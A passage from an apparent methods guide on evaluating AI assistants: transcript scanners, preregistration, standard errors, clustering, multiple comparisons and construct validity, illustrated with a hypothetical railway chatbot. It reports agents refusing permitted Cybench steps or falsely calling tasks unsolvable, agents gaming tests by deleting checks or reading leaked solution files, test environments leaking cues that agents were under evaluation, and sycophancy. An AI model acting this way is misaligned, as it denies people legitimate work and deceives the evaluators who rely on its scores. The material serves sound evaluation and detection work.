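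The Every Eval Ever collection, from which Reuel and colleagues took their data on runs, shows which fields people tend to fill in. Batzner and colleagues calculated the share of results that included each field in each of 31 reporting formats, then averaged those shares, giving every format equal weight.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
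| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

Averaging the formats equally makes the collection look better documented than it is. If every result counts equally, the platform is unknown or missing for 98% of results, because some of the largest sources omit it.

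Missing settings matter most when scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be random variation, which the threshold doesn't account for, but a reader usually can't tell which ones without the settings.

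### What transcripts reveal

The railway's suite has 950 items, so testing two models once on each item produces 1,900 transcripts. At two minutes per transcript, one person would need about 63 hours to read them all. Evaluators therefore read a sample and search the rest with *scanners*, which are programs or language models that look for a particular pattern.

Dubois and colleagues tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. Reading the attempts changed how the scores should be interpreted, because low scores on a capability probe suggest a lack of skill, and these also reflected what the models were willing to do.

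To find out how common refusals were, the researchers first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then wrote a scanner that uses a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it).

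On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. This accuracy may not carry over to subtler behaviour, since refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Some models had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so the researchers extended the definition of indirect refusal to cover this. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but then gives results for Sonnet 4, and a manifest for the scan would have shown which model did the scanning.

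Transcripts can also show that a model passed without doing the task. The Network gives examples such as searching for the answers online, removing a check that would have failed, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI staff used AI tools to find and fix such cases in their own evaluations.

The railway's agent family could have the same weakness. If the test copy of the booking system contains a file listing the refunds that the testers have set to fail, an assistant that reads it can report every failed refund correctly and pass all 50 items. Travellers' real refunds don't come with such a list, so the score wouldn't measure how the assistant handles them. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking first at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at models that solve hard items but fail easy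 ones.

Sometimes the fault is in the environment. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only after its release that some error messages revealed that the agent was being tested, because they showed the full path of the test's folder, which included the word "benchmark". Someone who had kept the agents' replies but not the tool results would have missed this.

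### How to build a scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them by hand, turn the general question into specific signals, build the scanner, validate it, and use the results. The exploration by hand is worth keeping, since the Cybench researchers learned about the refusals only by reading transcripts.

Scanners may continue the task in the transcript instead of classifying it, or report something that isn't there. They also tend to miss details in the middle of long texts. Dubois and colleagues recommend marking clearly where the transcript begins and ends, splitting long transcripts into parts, and making the scanner cite the messages that support its verdict so that a person can check a claim in seconds.

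Validation has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or nobody will know what it misses. False alarms also matter when the behaviour is rare. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of the railway's 1,900 transcripts, it will produce about 19 false alarms, possibly more than the real cases. The company's staff should therefore read every flagged transcript before reporting a rate of cheating.

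### Making the reading repeatable

Two careful people can read the same transcripts and reach different conclusions, because they choose different judges, rubrics, units of analysis and statistics. If they try several combinations and report the most interesting result, the finding may depend on those choices. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that records these choices and applies them the same way to every run.

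For each family of evaluations, the user writes a *Spec*, a reusable file that describes the task and defines the categories of behaviour. For its agent family, the railway could define "looks up the booking", "attempts the refund", "checks whether the refund worked" and "reports to the traveller". It would then use the same four definitions for models A and B and for next year's model.

Transect has two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract facts already in the log, such as the number of tokens in each turn, without using a language model. Judged scanners use one or more models to label what the agent was doing. The user can run one judge once, run it several times, or have several judges label the transcript separately. Transect stores each judge's answer and links the labels to the relevant part of the transcript.

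To make an analysis repeatable, Pilditch and colleagues advise keeping the transcripts, the list of selected runs, the Spec, the judge settings, any custom code, the software and model versions, and the stored labels. Another evaluator can then check the stored labels without rerunning the judges, which may produce different labels. The company still needs some labels from its staff to check whether the judges are right.

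Even the name of a category can influence a judge, so Transect includes a test that changes the names but keeps the definitions. If many labels change when "checks whether the refund worked" becomes "category C", the judge was relying on the name more than the definition.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a single long run, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work, and generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents. A grade for the finished paper wouldn't have shown that the agent spent most of its effort on operational work and on writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses.

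The result describes one run, and Pilditch and colleagues don't offer it as a general assessment of the agent. Transect's built-in classifier also labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Because so much of the work was delegated, a reviewer would have to read many of the sub-agents' transcripts before relying on those labels.

### Open logs and secret items

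Complete transcripts contain the test items. If the railway publishes the transcripts, a future model may learn the answers in training and score well without behaving any better with travellers. If it keeps them secret, outsiders can't check whether the items were sound or the scorer worked.

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on data that nobody else has. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says the programme will start with models that process images and text, and aims to be more rigorous than public benchmarks by withholding the test data from models beforehand. Because the data is secret, outsiders have to trust NIST to find the broken items.

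Evaluators can reduce the conflict without removing it. The railway could publish its manifest, its scoring code and a sample of items from each template, and keep the rest private. The separate item file in Every Eval Ever makes this easy. The company could also let an independent auditor read all the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

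The company can also publish the hash of its private item file before the run. When it later releases the items, anyone can confirm that it didn't swap them after seeing the results. The hash doesn't show whether the items are any good. Publishing a separate hash for each item is risky, because an outsider who knows the template could generate likely items and look for matching hashes. Adding a long random string to each item before hashing prevents this, provided the company keeps the string secret until it releases the items.

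Private items also become less private each time the company tests a hosted model, because the test sends them to the provider. The Network notes that providers differ in how long they keep data, so the company should check their terms before the first run. It should also record which providers have received which items, so that it can replace the most exposed items first.

### Versions and retired items

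A bug fix changes only the last digit of a version number, but it can still change the scores. If the railway's script misread "10.14 pm" in version 1.0.1 and reads it correctly in version 1.0.2, a model tested with the newer script may score higher without being any better. Because the company kept its transcripts, it can run the new script on the old replies and score both models the same way. A change to the items is harder to correct for, since the old model never answered the new ones. The company would have to test one model on both sets of items to learn how much of the difference in scores comes from the items.

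The staff also need to remove items that turn out to be broken or have leaked. Suppose they discover that six of the 300 timetables in the family on inventing facts do contain the answer, in a footnote. Model A failed all six and model B failed three. Without them, model A's pass rate rises from 80% to 81.6% (240 of 294) and model B's from 82% to 82.7% (243 of 294), which halves model B's lead.

The company is right to remove the six items. But the staff probably found them by reading failures, and searching for faults only among one model's failures would favour that model. The staff should check the timetables for all 300 items without looking at the scores. The company should then publish the results with and without the six items, and keep those items on file with the date and reason for their removal.

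An item that every model passes no longer helps the company choose between models, but it may still reveal an update that makes the assistant worse. The company can move such items to a separate set that it runs after each update and leaves out of comparisons.

### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means fixing the plan before collecting the data. In the Network's version, evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report this early makes them decide which tables to publish before they know which model will look better in them.

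The railway could preregister by completing most of its manifest in advance and publishing it with a date. It would add the number of trials, the rules for retries and exclusions, the conditions for retiring an item, and the main comparison, such as model A against model B on reporting failed refunds. It could still change the plan if the booking system broke down, as long as it explained the change in the report.

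Preregistration seems to be rare, though the evidence is weak. Reuel and colleagues' schema has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks. The schema is new, so there may be plans that nobody has linked yet.

A plan can't anticipate everything staff will notice in the transcripts. If they see that model A misreports refunds mainly when the traveller is in a hurry, they should publish the observation and say they found it after the run. To test it, they would write new items, half with a hurried traveller and half without, and preregister the comparison.

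## How certain a family's score is

Model A's pass rate in the pressure family is 0.90. If the railway company had written 400 different items, or run the same ones on another day, the rate would probably have been slightly different. The *standard error* estimates how large such differences typically are.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of items that the tester could have written. The company wants to know the pass rate over that pool, since travellers will argue about other trains than the ones in the test. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which items the tester drew and how the model replied. It doesn't account for a judge that passes bad replies, or scenarios that don't resemble real disputes.

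### From a pass rate to a standard error

Each item scores 1 or 0. If the true pass rate is p, a single score has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p × (1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of n scores has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the pass rate and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

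standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Model A's standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400), or 0.015. An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.93. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items.

The calculation is simple, but most harnesses leave it to the user. Of the 57 harnesses Zhao and colleagues examined, 22.8% quantify uncertainty, and none of the 24 that compute a single metric or test a single capability do so. Separate software can do the calculation instead. For example, *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that works on the output of HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness.

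### Four wordings of one dispute

The formula treats every item as independent, but the pressure family's 400 items are 100 scenarios in four wordings each, and a model that gives in to one wording of a scenario will probably give in to the others.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the scores within a scenario are. At 0, two wordings of one scenario are no more alike than items from different scenarios. At 1, they always get the same score. Suppose it is 0.6. The variance of the sum of four scores contains the four separate variances plus 12 shared terms, because each score pairs with three others. Each shared term is 0.6 times a single variance, so the sum has 4 + 12 × 0.6 = 11.2 times the variance of one score, where independent items would have 4. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

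design effect = 1 + (items per scenario − 1) × ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8

The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 0.015 to 0.025, and the confidence interval widens to 0.85–0.95. The 400 items give the same precision as about 143 independent items (400 ÷ 2.8). With a correlation of 1, they would give the same precision as 100.

Miller's *clustered standard error* accounts for the correlation using the scores themselves, so the company doesn't have to guess it. For every pair of items from the same scenario, it multiplies the two scores' distances from the overall mean and adds the product to the variance. Pairs that pass or fail together make the error larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

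The railway's uncorrected standard error of 0.015 is 40% too small, and errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small.

How much clustering matters depends on what the items share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate many variants of each school maths problem. The correlation between variants of the same problem was about 0.74. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Drawing ten variants from each of ten templates raised it to 9.2. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the true score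 only 51% of the time. Coding tasks from the same software repository had a correlation of only about 0.04. The railway's four wordings are more like the maths variants, so a correlation of 0.6 is plausible.

A sample with very few sources can't show how much the sources differ. Qiu drew 40 coding tasks from two repositories and estimated the error by resampling whole repositories. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Using the correlation from earlier results on other systems raised coverage to about 95%. The railway's 100 scenarios are enough for Miller's formula, but a family built on three booking procedures would need a correlation from earlier results.

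Qiu also warns against treating every grouping as clustering. On MATH-500, problems of the same subject and difficulty had a correlation of 0.40, but this added no uncertainty when every sample contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties. If the railway always uses the same mix of fare and platform questions, differences between those types don't make its score less certain.

### More trials or more items

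Running each item several times reduces only part of the error:

variance of the score = (variance between items + variance between trials ÷ trials per item) ÷ number of items

Model A passed 30 of the 50 items in the agent family, with one trial each. The two variances in the brackets add up to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the standard error is 0.069. If model A would always pass the same 30 items, all of the variance is between items, and extra trials would not reduce the error. If it has a 60% chance of passing each item, all of the variance is between trials, and four trials per item would halve the error to 0.035. If the variance is split evenly between items and trials, four trials per item would reduce the error to 0.055.

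Writing 150 more items and running all 200 once takes the same number of trials and gives an error of 0.035 in all three cases. New items are therefore never worse than repeats for the same number of trials, as long as they aren't near copies of the old ones. But agent items take a lot of work to build, so repeats may be the better choice.

Evidence is mixed on how much agent results vary between runs. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran several models ten times per task on GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools. On most tasks, a model passed all ten attempts or failed all ten, so repeats would add little. But in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple pass-or-fail sampling predicts, especially with agents.

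A pilot can settle the question for a particular probe. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) run 100 random items ten times each to estimate the variance between items and between trials. They then choose enough trials per item to make the trials' contribution to the variance much smaller than the items' contribution. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variance similarly into three levels, which correspond to the railway's scenarios, items and trials.

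When a family has 50 items and each is run ten times, the tester should average each item's trials and then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages, because the 500 results aren't independent.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature to save on trials can increase the variance between questions and change the average score. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions where that chance was above one half and always fails those where it was below. The variance between trials disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances instead run from one third to 1, setting the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

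### Small samples and no failures

Suppose the company rewrites the assistant's instructions and model A then passes all 50 agent items. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which wrongly implies that 50 successes rule out any chance of failure.

For this reason, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the standard formula on small tests. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when there are many items. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval, which is the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters passes + 1 and failures + 1. For 50 passes out of 50, both intervals start at about 0.93.

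In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. For clustered items, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size. The Bayesian methods had some advantage because the true pass rates came from the same distribution that those methods assume. But in simulations of models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones.

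There is no agreed minimum number of items. Bowyer and colleagues mention "a few hundred" in their title but reject any fixed cut-off. Luettgau and colleagues give 20–30 per group as a rule of thumb for conventional tests, and the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics below 15. How close the score is to 0 or 1 also matters. For model A's original 0.60 on 50 items, the standard interval is 0.46–0.74 and the Wilson interval is 0.46–0.72, a difference that would hardly change a decision.

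After a run without failures, the company mostly wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 50 trials the bound is 5.8%. (This is lower than the 7% implied by the intervals above because the whole 5% chance of error is on one side.) If 1,000 refunds fail in a year, the assistant could misinform as many as 58 travellers. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

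The trials must be independent. If a model passed all 400 items in the pressure family, 3 ÷ 400 would give an upper bound of 0.75% on its failure rate, but with an effective sample of 143 the bound is 2.1%. The company couldn't estimate the correlation between items from these scores, because they would all be the same. It would have to use the correlation from another model's results or, more cautiously, count only the 100 scenarios as independent trials.

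### Comparing two models

Model B passed 40 of the 50 agent items and model A passed 30, a gap of 0.20. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, their squared errors add up:

error of the gap = √(0.0048 + 0.0032) = 0.089

The gap is 2.24 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.025. If the two models were equally truthful, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.02 to 0.38, so model B could be slightly or much better.

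Model A's interval (0.46–0.74) overlaps model B's (0.69–0.91) even though the interval for the gap between their scores excludes zero, so checking only for overlap would be a mistake. Luettgau and colleagues would call partly overlapping intervals inconclusive, and they treat complete overlap as evidence that two models perform equally. The second rule is risky with small samples, because wide intervals overlap easily.

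Both models attempted the same 50 items, so the tester can also compare them item by item. This *paired* comparison removes the effect of items that are easy or hard for both. Suppose both models passed 28 items and both failed 8, while only model B passed another 12 and only model A passed the remaining 2. The standard error of the gap falls from 0.089 to about 0.070, and the p-value falls to about 0.004.

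That p-value is too low, because only the 14 items on which the models disagree carry information about which is better. An exact test gives a p-value of 1.3%, the probability that 14 fair coin flips would split 12 to 2 or more unevenly. Pairing strengthens the case for model B here, but by less than the standard formula suggests. It also requires the score of every item, so someone who has only two published pass rates can't do it.

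Miller's sample-size formula shows before a run whether a family is large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level, it is:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the per-item gap ÷ gap²

Without pairing, the variance for the agent family is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, so detecting a gap of 0.20 takes about 79 items. With the paired results above, the variance is 0.24 and about 48 items are enough. Smaller gaps need many more items. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. In another, with 198 questions, raising the number of trials per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

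### Four comparisons at once

The company compares the models on four families, and each comparison can produce a false alarm. If the models were equally good on all four, independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 18.5% of the time.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0125. The table gives the unpaired results for all four families, using the design effect of 2.8 for both models in the pressure family.

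| Family | Gap (A minus B) | Standard error | p-value | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refusing harmless requests | +0.10 | 0.030 | 0.0007 | 0.0125 |
| Reporting its own work truthfully | −0.20 | 0.089 | 0.0253 | 0.0250 |
| Holding a correct answer | +0.08 | 0.041 | 0.0498 | 0.0375 |
| Not inventing facts | −0.02 | 0.032 | 0.53 | 0.0500 |

Only the gap on harmless requests passes the Bonferroni threshold. The gap on truthful reporting is twice as large but doesn't pass because that family has so few items.

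Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes it easy to miss real differences. *False-discovery control* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the company declares real. In the usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. The first threshold is one quarter of 5%, the second is two quarters, and so on. The tester finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, then accepts that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value as real.

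Here the procedure also accepts only the first gap, because the p-value for the second, truthful reporting, is 0.0253, just above the threshold of 0.0250. If the company had ignored the clustering in the pressure family, that family's p-value would have been about 0.001 instead of 0.0498. The truthful-reporting gap would then have ranked third, where the threshold is 0.0375, and passed. An error in analysing one family can therefore change the result for another. If the company accepts a false-discovery rate of 10%, the thresholds double and the first three gaps all pass.

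If the company had preregistered truthful reporting as its main comparison, it could test that gap at the usual 5% level, and a p-value of 0.025 would be significant. Otherwise, it makes sense to write more agent items next, because a p-value so close to the threshold is a poor reason either to dismiss a 20-point gap or to rely on it.

### Pulling extreme scores towards the mean

So far, each family's score has depended only on its own items. A *hierarchical model* assumes that an AI model's true family scores are scattered around a common mean, so the other families provide some evidence about each one. Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's software for fitting such models, to handle trials within items, items within subjects, and several AI models at once.

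Estimates from such a model move towards the mean, an effect called *shrinkage*. In a simplified form:

adjusted score = w × family score + (1 − w) × mean

w = between-family variance ÷ (between-family variance + squared standard error)

Model A's four scores have a mean of 0.8125. If its true family scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the between-family variance is 0.01. The agent family's squared standard error is 0.0048, so w is 0.01 ÷ 0.0148, or about 0.68. This raises the family's score from 0.60 to an adjusted 0.67. The pressure family has a much smaller standard error, so its score only changes from 0.90 to 0.895.

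The adjustment is there because the lowest score in a small family is often low partly through bad luck. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything together. Shrinkage does reduce extreme gaps. With the same 0.10 for model B, the truthful-reporting gap falls from 0.20 to 0.14. But unlike a Bonferroni correction, shrinkage doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

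Shrinkage can hide a real weakness. The agent family is the only one in which the assistant uses tools, and the company may learn little about how the assistant reports a failed refund from its good answers to questions about timetables. If model A's true rate is 0.60, the adjusted rate of 0.67 makes it look safer than it is. Shrinkage most changes the scores of families with the fewest items, and these are often the expensive agent tests where a failure matters most.

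The size of the adjustment also depends on the standard deviation assumed between families. A value of 0.05 would give an adjusted score of 0.74, while 0.15 would give 0.64. Model A's four scores suggest about 0.15, but four families are too few to estimate it well. HiBayES combines the data with a *prior*, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, the prior implies that subjects probably differ by only one or two percentage points when pass rates are near 80%. Their thousands of items were enough to override that prior, but 50 items might not be.

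Luettgau and colleagues reply that the prior is at least written down, so others can criticise it and try another. The analyst can also change which families the statistical model treats as related. If the company adds more agent families, it can pool them with one another and keep them separate from the direct questions. The pull also weakens as evidence accumulates. If model A still scored 0.60 on 500 agent items, its adjusted score would be 0.61.

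Hierarchical estimates also seem to be steadier when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that on an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. But steady estimates can still be wrong. In simulations in Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that shrinkage can make intervals too narrow when pass rates are close to 0% or 100%.

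The company should publish both scores. The adjusted score is probably the better estimate if the families are similar, but the company should use the raw 0.60 and its interval to decide whether to investigate the refund failures.

### Stopping when the score is precise enough

Evaluators usually fix the number of trials in advance, even though some families need far fewer than others. In August 2026 Pilditch introduced optstop, an open-source tool from the AI Security Institute that works with Inspect and can end part of a run early. It uses a hierarchical model to update the interval around the score as results arrive. It ends that part of the run when the interval is narrow enough (0.05 wide by default) or has stopped getting noticeably narrower.

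Pilditch tested it in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten trials each. All the planned trials ran, while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, 81.1% on average. The scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

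Stopping early can save many trials when each item has ten, since later repeats often add little. The railway's suite has one trial per item, so stopping early would mean losing items, and Pilditch acknowledges that smaller designs offer smaller savings. The agent family couldn't meet the first rule anyway, because an interval only 0.05 wide around a pass rate of 0.60 would take about 1,800 independent items at the tool's default 97% level. The second rule could end the run while the interval was still wide, so the company should report which rule applied, which Optstop records.

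Stopping early is more dangerous when the decision to stop depends on which model is ahead. Someone who checks the p-value after every item and stops once it falls below 0.05 will have a false alarm rate far above 5%. Optstop avoids this problem because its stopping rule uses only precision. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues instead propose *sequential testing*, a family of methods designed for checking results repeatedly during a run.

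The items also need to be shuffled, which Inspect doesn't do by default. Otherwise the first hundred pressure items might cover only a few destinations, and the score could look settled before the model reached the others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying the tool on a finished run first, then letting it record its decisions during a full run, and only then letting it stop trials.

Optstop requires more evidence when the success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success can matter a lot in a test for a dangerous capability. It has no such safeguard for rates near 100%. In the railway's suite a pass means good behaviour, so an assistant that misreports one refund in 200 would score 99.5%, and Optstop would not require extra evidence. Before using the tool, the company should reverse the scoring so that each misreported refund counts as a 1.

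## What narrow probes can and cannot show

With thousands of agent items, the railway company would know model B's pass rate almost exactly but could still be wrong about how model B treats travellers. The items might measure something other than truthfulness, or the model might behave differently on the company's website.

### Two steps beyond the score

Model B passed 40 of its 50 agent items. The company wants to conclude from this that model B reports its own work truthfully, and therefore that it will tell travellers when a refund has failed.

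To conclude from the passes that the assistant is truthful, the company has to assume that truthfulness produced them. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct, here truthfulness. If the refund fails in all 50 items, an assistant could pass every item by always reporting a failure, so the company also needs items in which the refund succeeds. Failed items can mislead too, because a model that misreads an error message may give a false report without any tendency to cover up its mistakes.

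To infer behaviour in use from the trait, the company has to assume *external validity*, meaning that the test resembles real use in every respect that affects the behaviour. A test conversation might have five messages and a clear error code, while a real one might have fifty messages and a booking system that returns nothing. Some of these differences won't matter, but the company can't tell which from the score.

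A probe can satisfy one assumption without the other. If the company built items from last month's real conversations, the pass rate on those items might predict next month's complaints quite well, even if nobody could name the trait the items measure.

### How well benchmark makers support their claims

Many benchmark makers leave these assumptions unchecked. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers, published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, to 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and metrics, and its creators' claims.

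Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property to be measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% made the more direct check on external validity, comparing their results with a more realistic setting.

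Test items chosen for convenience can undermine a claim even when each item is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't predict how well a model would handle harder arithmetic.

The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample, so the review is mostly about how people test capabilities.

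### Comparing behaviours and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check construct validity with correlations. Different methods of measuring the same trait should give results that agree (*convergent* evidence), and measures of different traits should agree less (*discriminant* evidence). A tester needs both kinds of evidence, since two probes might agree only because models that follow instructions well score higher on both.

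Suppose 30 models took four probes from the company's crossed grid of behaviours and methods. The table uses invented data to show the correlation between each pair of probes across the models. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Holds answer, multiple choice | Doesn't invent facts, multiple choice | Holds answer, conversation |
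|---|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't invent facts, multiple choice** | 0.70 | | |
| **Holds answer, conversation** | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
| **Doesn't invent facts, conversation** | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The two multiple-choice probes correlate at 0.70, although they test different behaviours. The two probes of holding an answer, one multiple-choice and one conversational, correlate at only 0.30. The conversation probe on inventing facts is a better predictor of which models keep their answers in conversation (0.65) than the multiple-choice probe on holding answers. These scores reflect the method more than the behaviour, so the company shouldn't describe any of them as a measure of a general trait.

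The company can't do this with models A and B alone, because two points always lie on a straight line, so any correlation comes out as 1 or −1. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) released the item scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks with *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A tester can get enough models by running a new probe on some of those 53 and comparing the results with the released scores, without rerunning the benchmarks.

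Their analysis found patterns much like those in the invented table. After they excluded eight benchmarks with technical problems or too little difference between models, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Some pairs of benchmarks labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" had correlations near or below zero.

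Desai and colleagues then tested whether a shared concept or a shared score format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. Format predicted it better, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they grouped formats into just two categories, judge-scored and all others, format's coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept's fell to about zero. However, the benchmarks didn't form a fully crossed design, so this comparison can't separate concept and format as cleanly as the railway's grid could.

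BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models, but it may largely measure reasoning ability. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Earlier work using factor analysis, which looks for traits shared by many scores, had suggested the same.

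Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. "Bias" may cover several distinct behaviours, each of which a benchmark measures well. The strong correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could also come from general ability, which the analysis didn't control for. Some benchmarks did what their makers intended. For example, OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, fitted its own label much better than any capability label tested.

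### Whether sycophancy probes agree

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks with different definitions. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, another counts how often it agrees with a user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and the third, ELEPHANT, measures how far it protects the user's self-image. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, even two tests of agreement with users ranked the same models in nearly unrelated orders.

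*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) offers causal evidence for treating sycophantic praise and agreement as separate behaviours. Adjusting models' internal activations to change how much they praised users didn't change how much they gave in to users on existing benchmarks. The paper concludes that an improvement on one measure shouldn't be assumed to carry over to others. The outside evidence is stronger for agreement than for praise, because there was no benchmark of praise in natural conversations to check against.

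*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that ratings of flattery and agreement both rose in all 30 tasks when researchers made chatbots more sycophantic. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied both ratings, so some of the match could come from using one judge. The results are still compatible with *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, because a general push towards pleasing the user could raise two behaviours that otherwise vary separately.

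Comparing a probe with human perception is another useful check. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire refined over three studies in which people rated conversations. Three language models using the questionnaire could tell a highly sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one on every part of the scale. Distinguishing chatbots that were deliberately made different is easier than ranking ordinary ones, so this result doesn't establish that the scale would detect small differences between models A and B.

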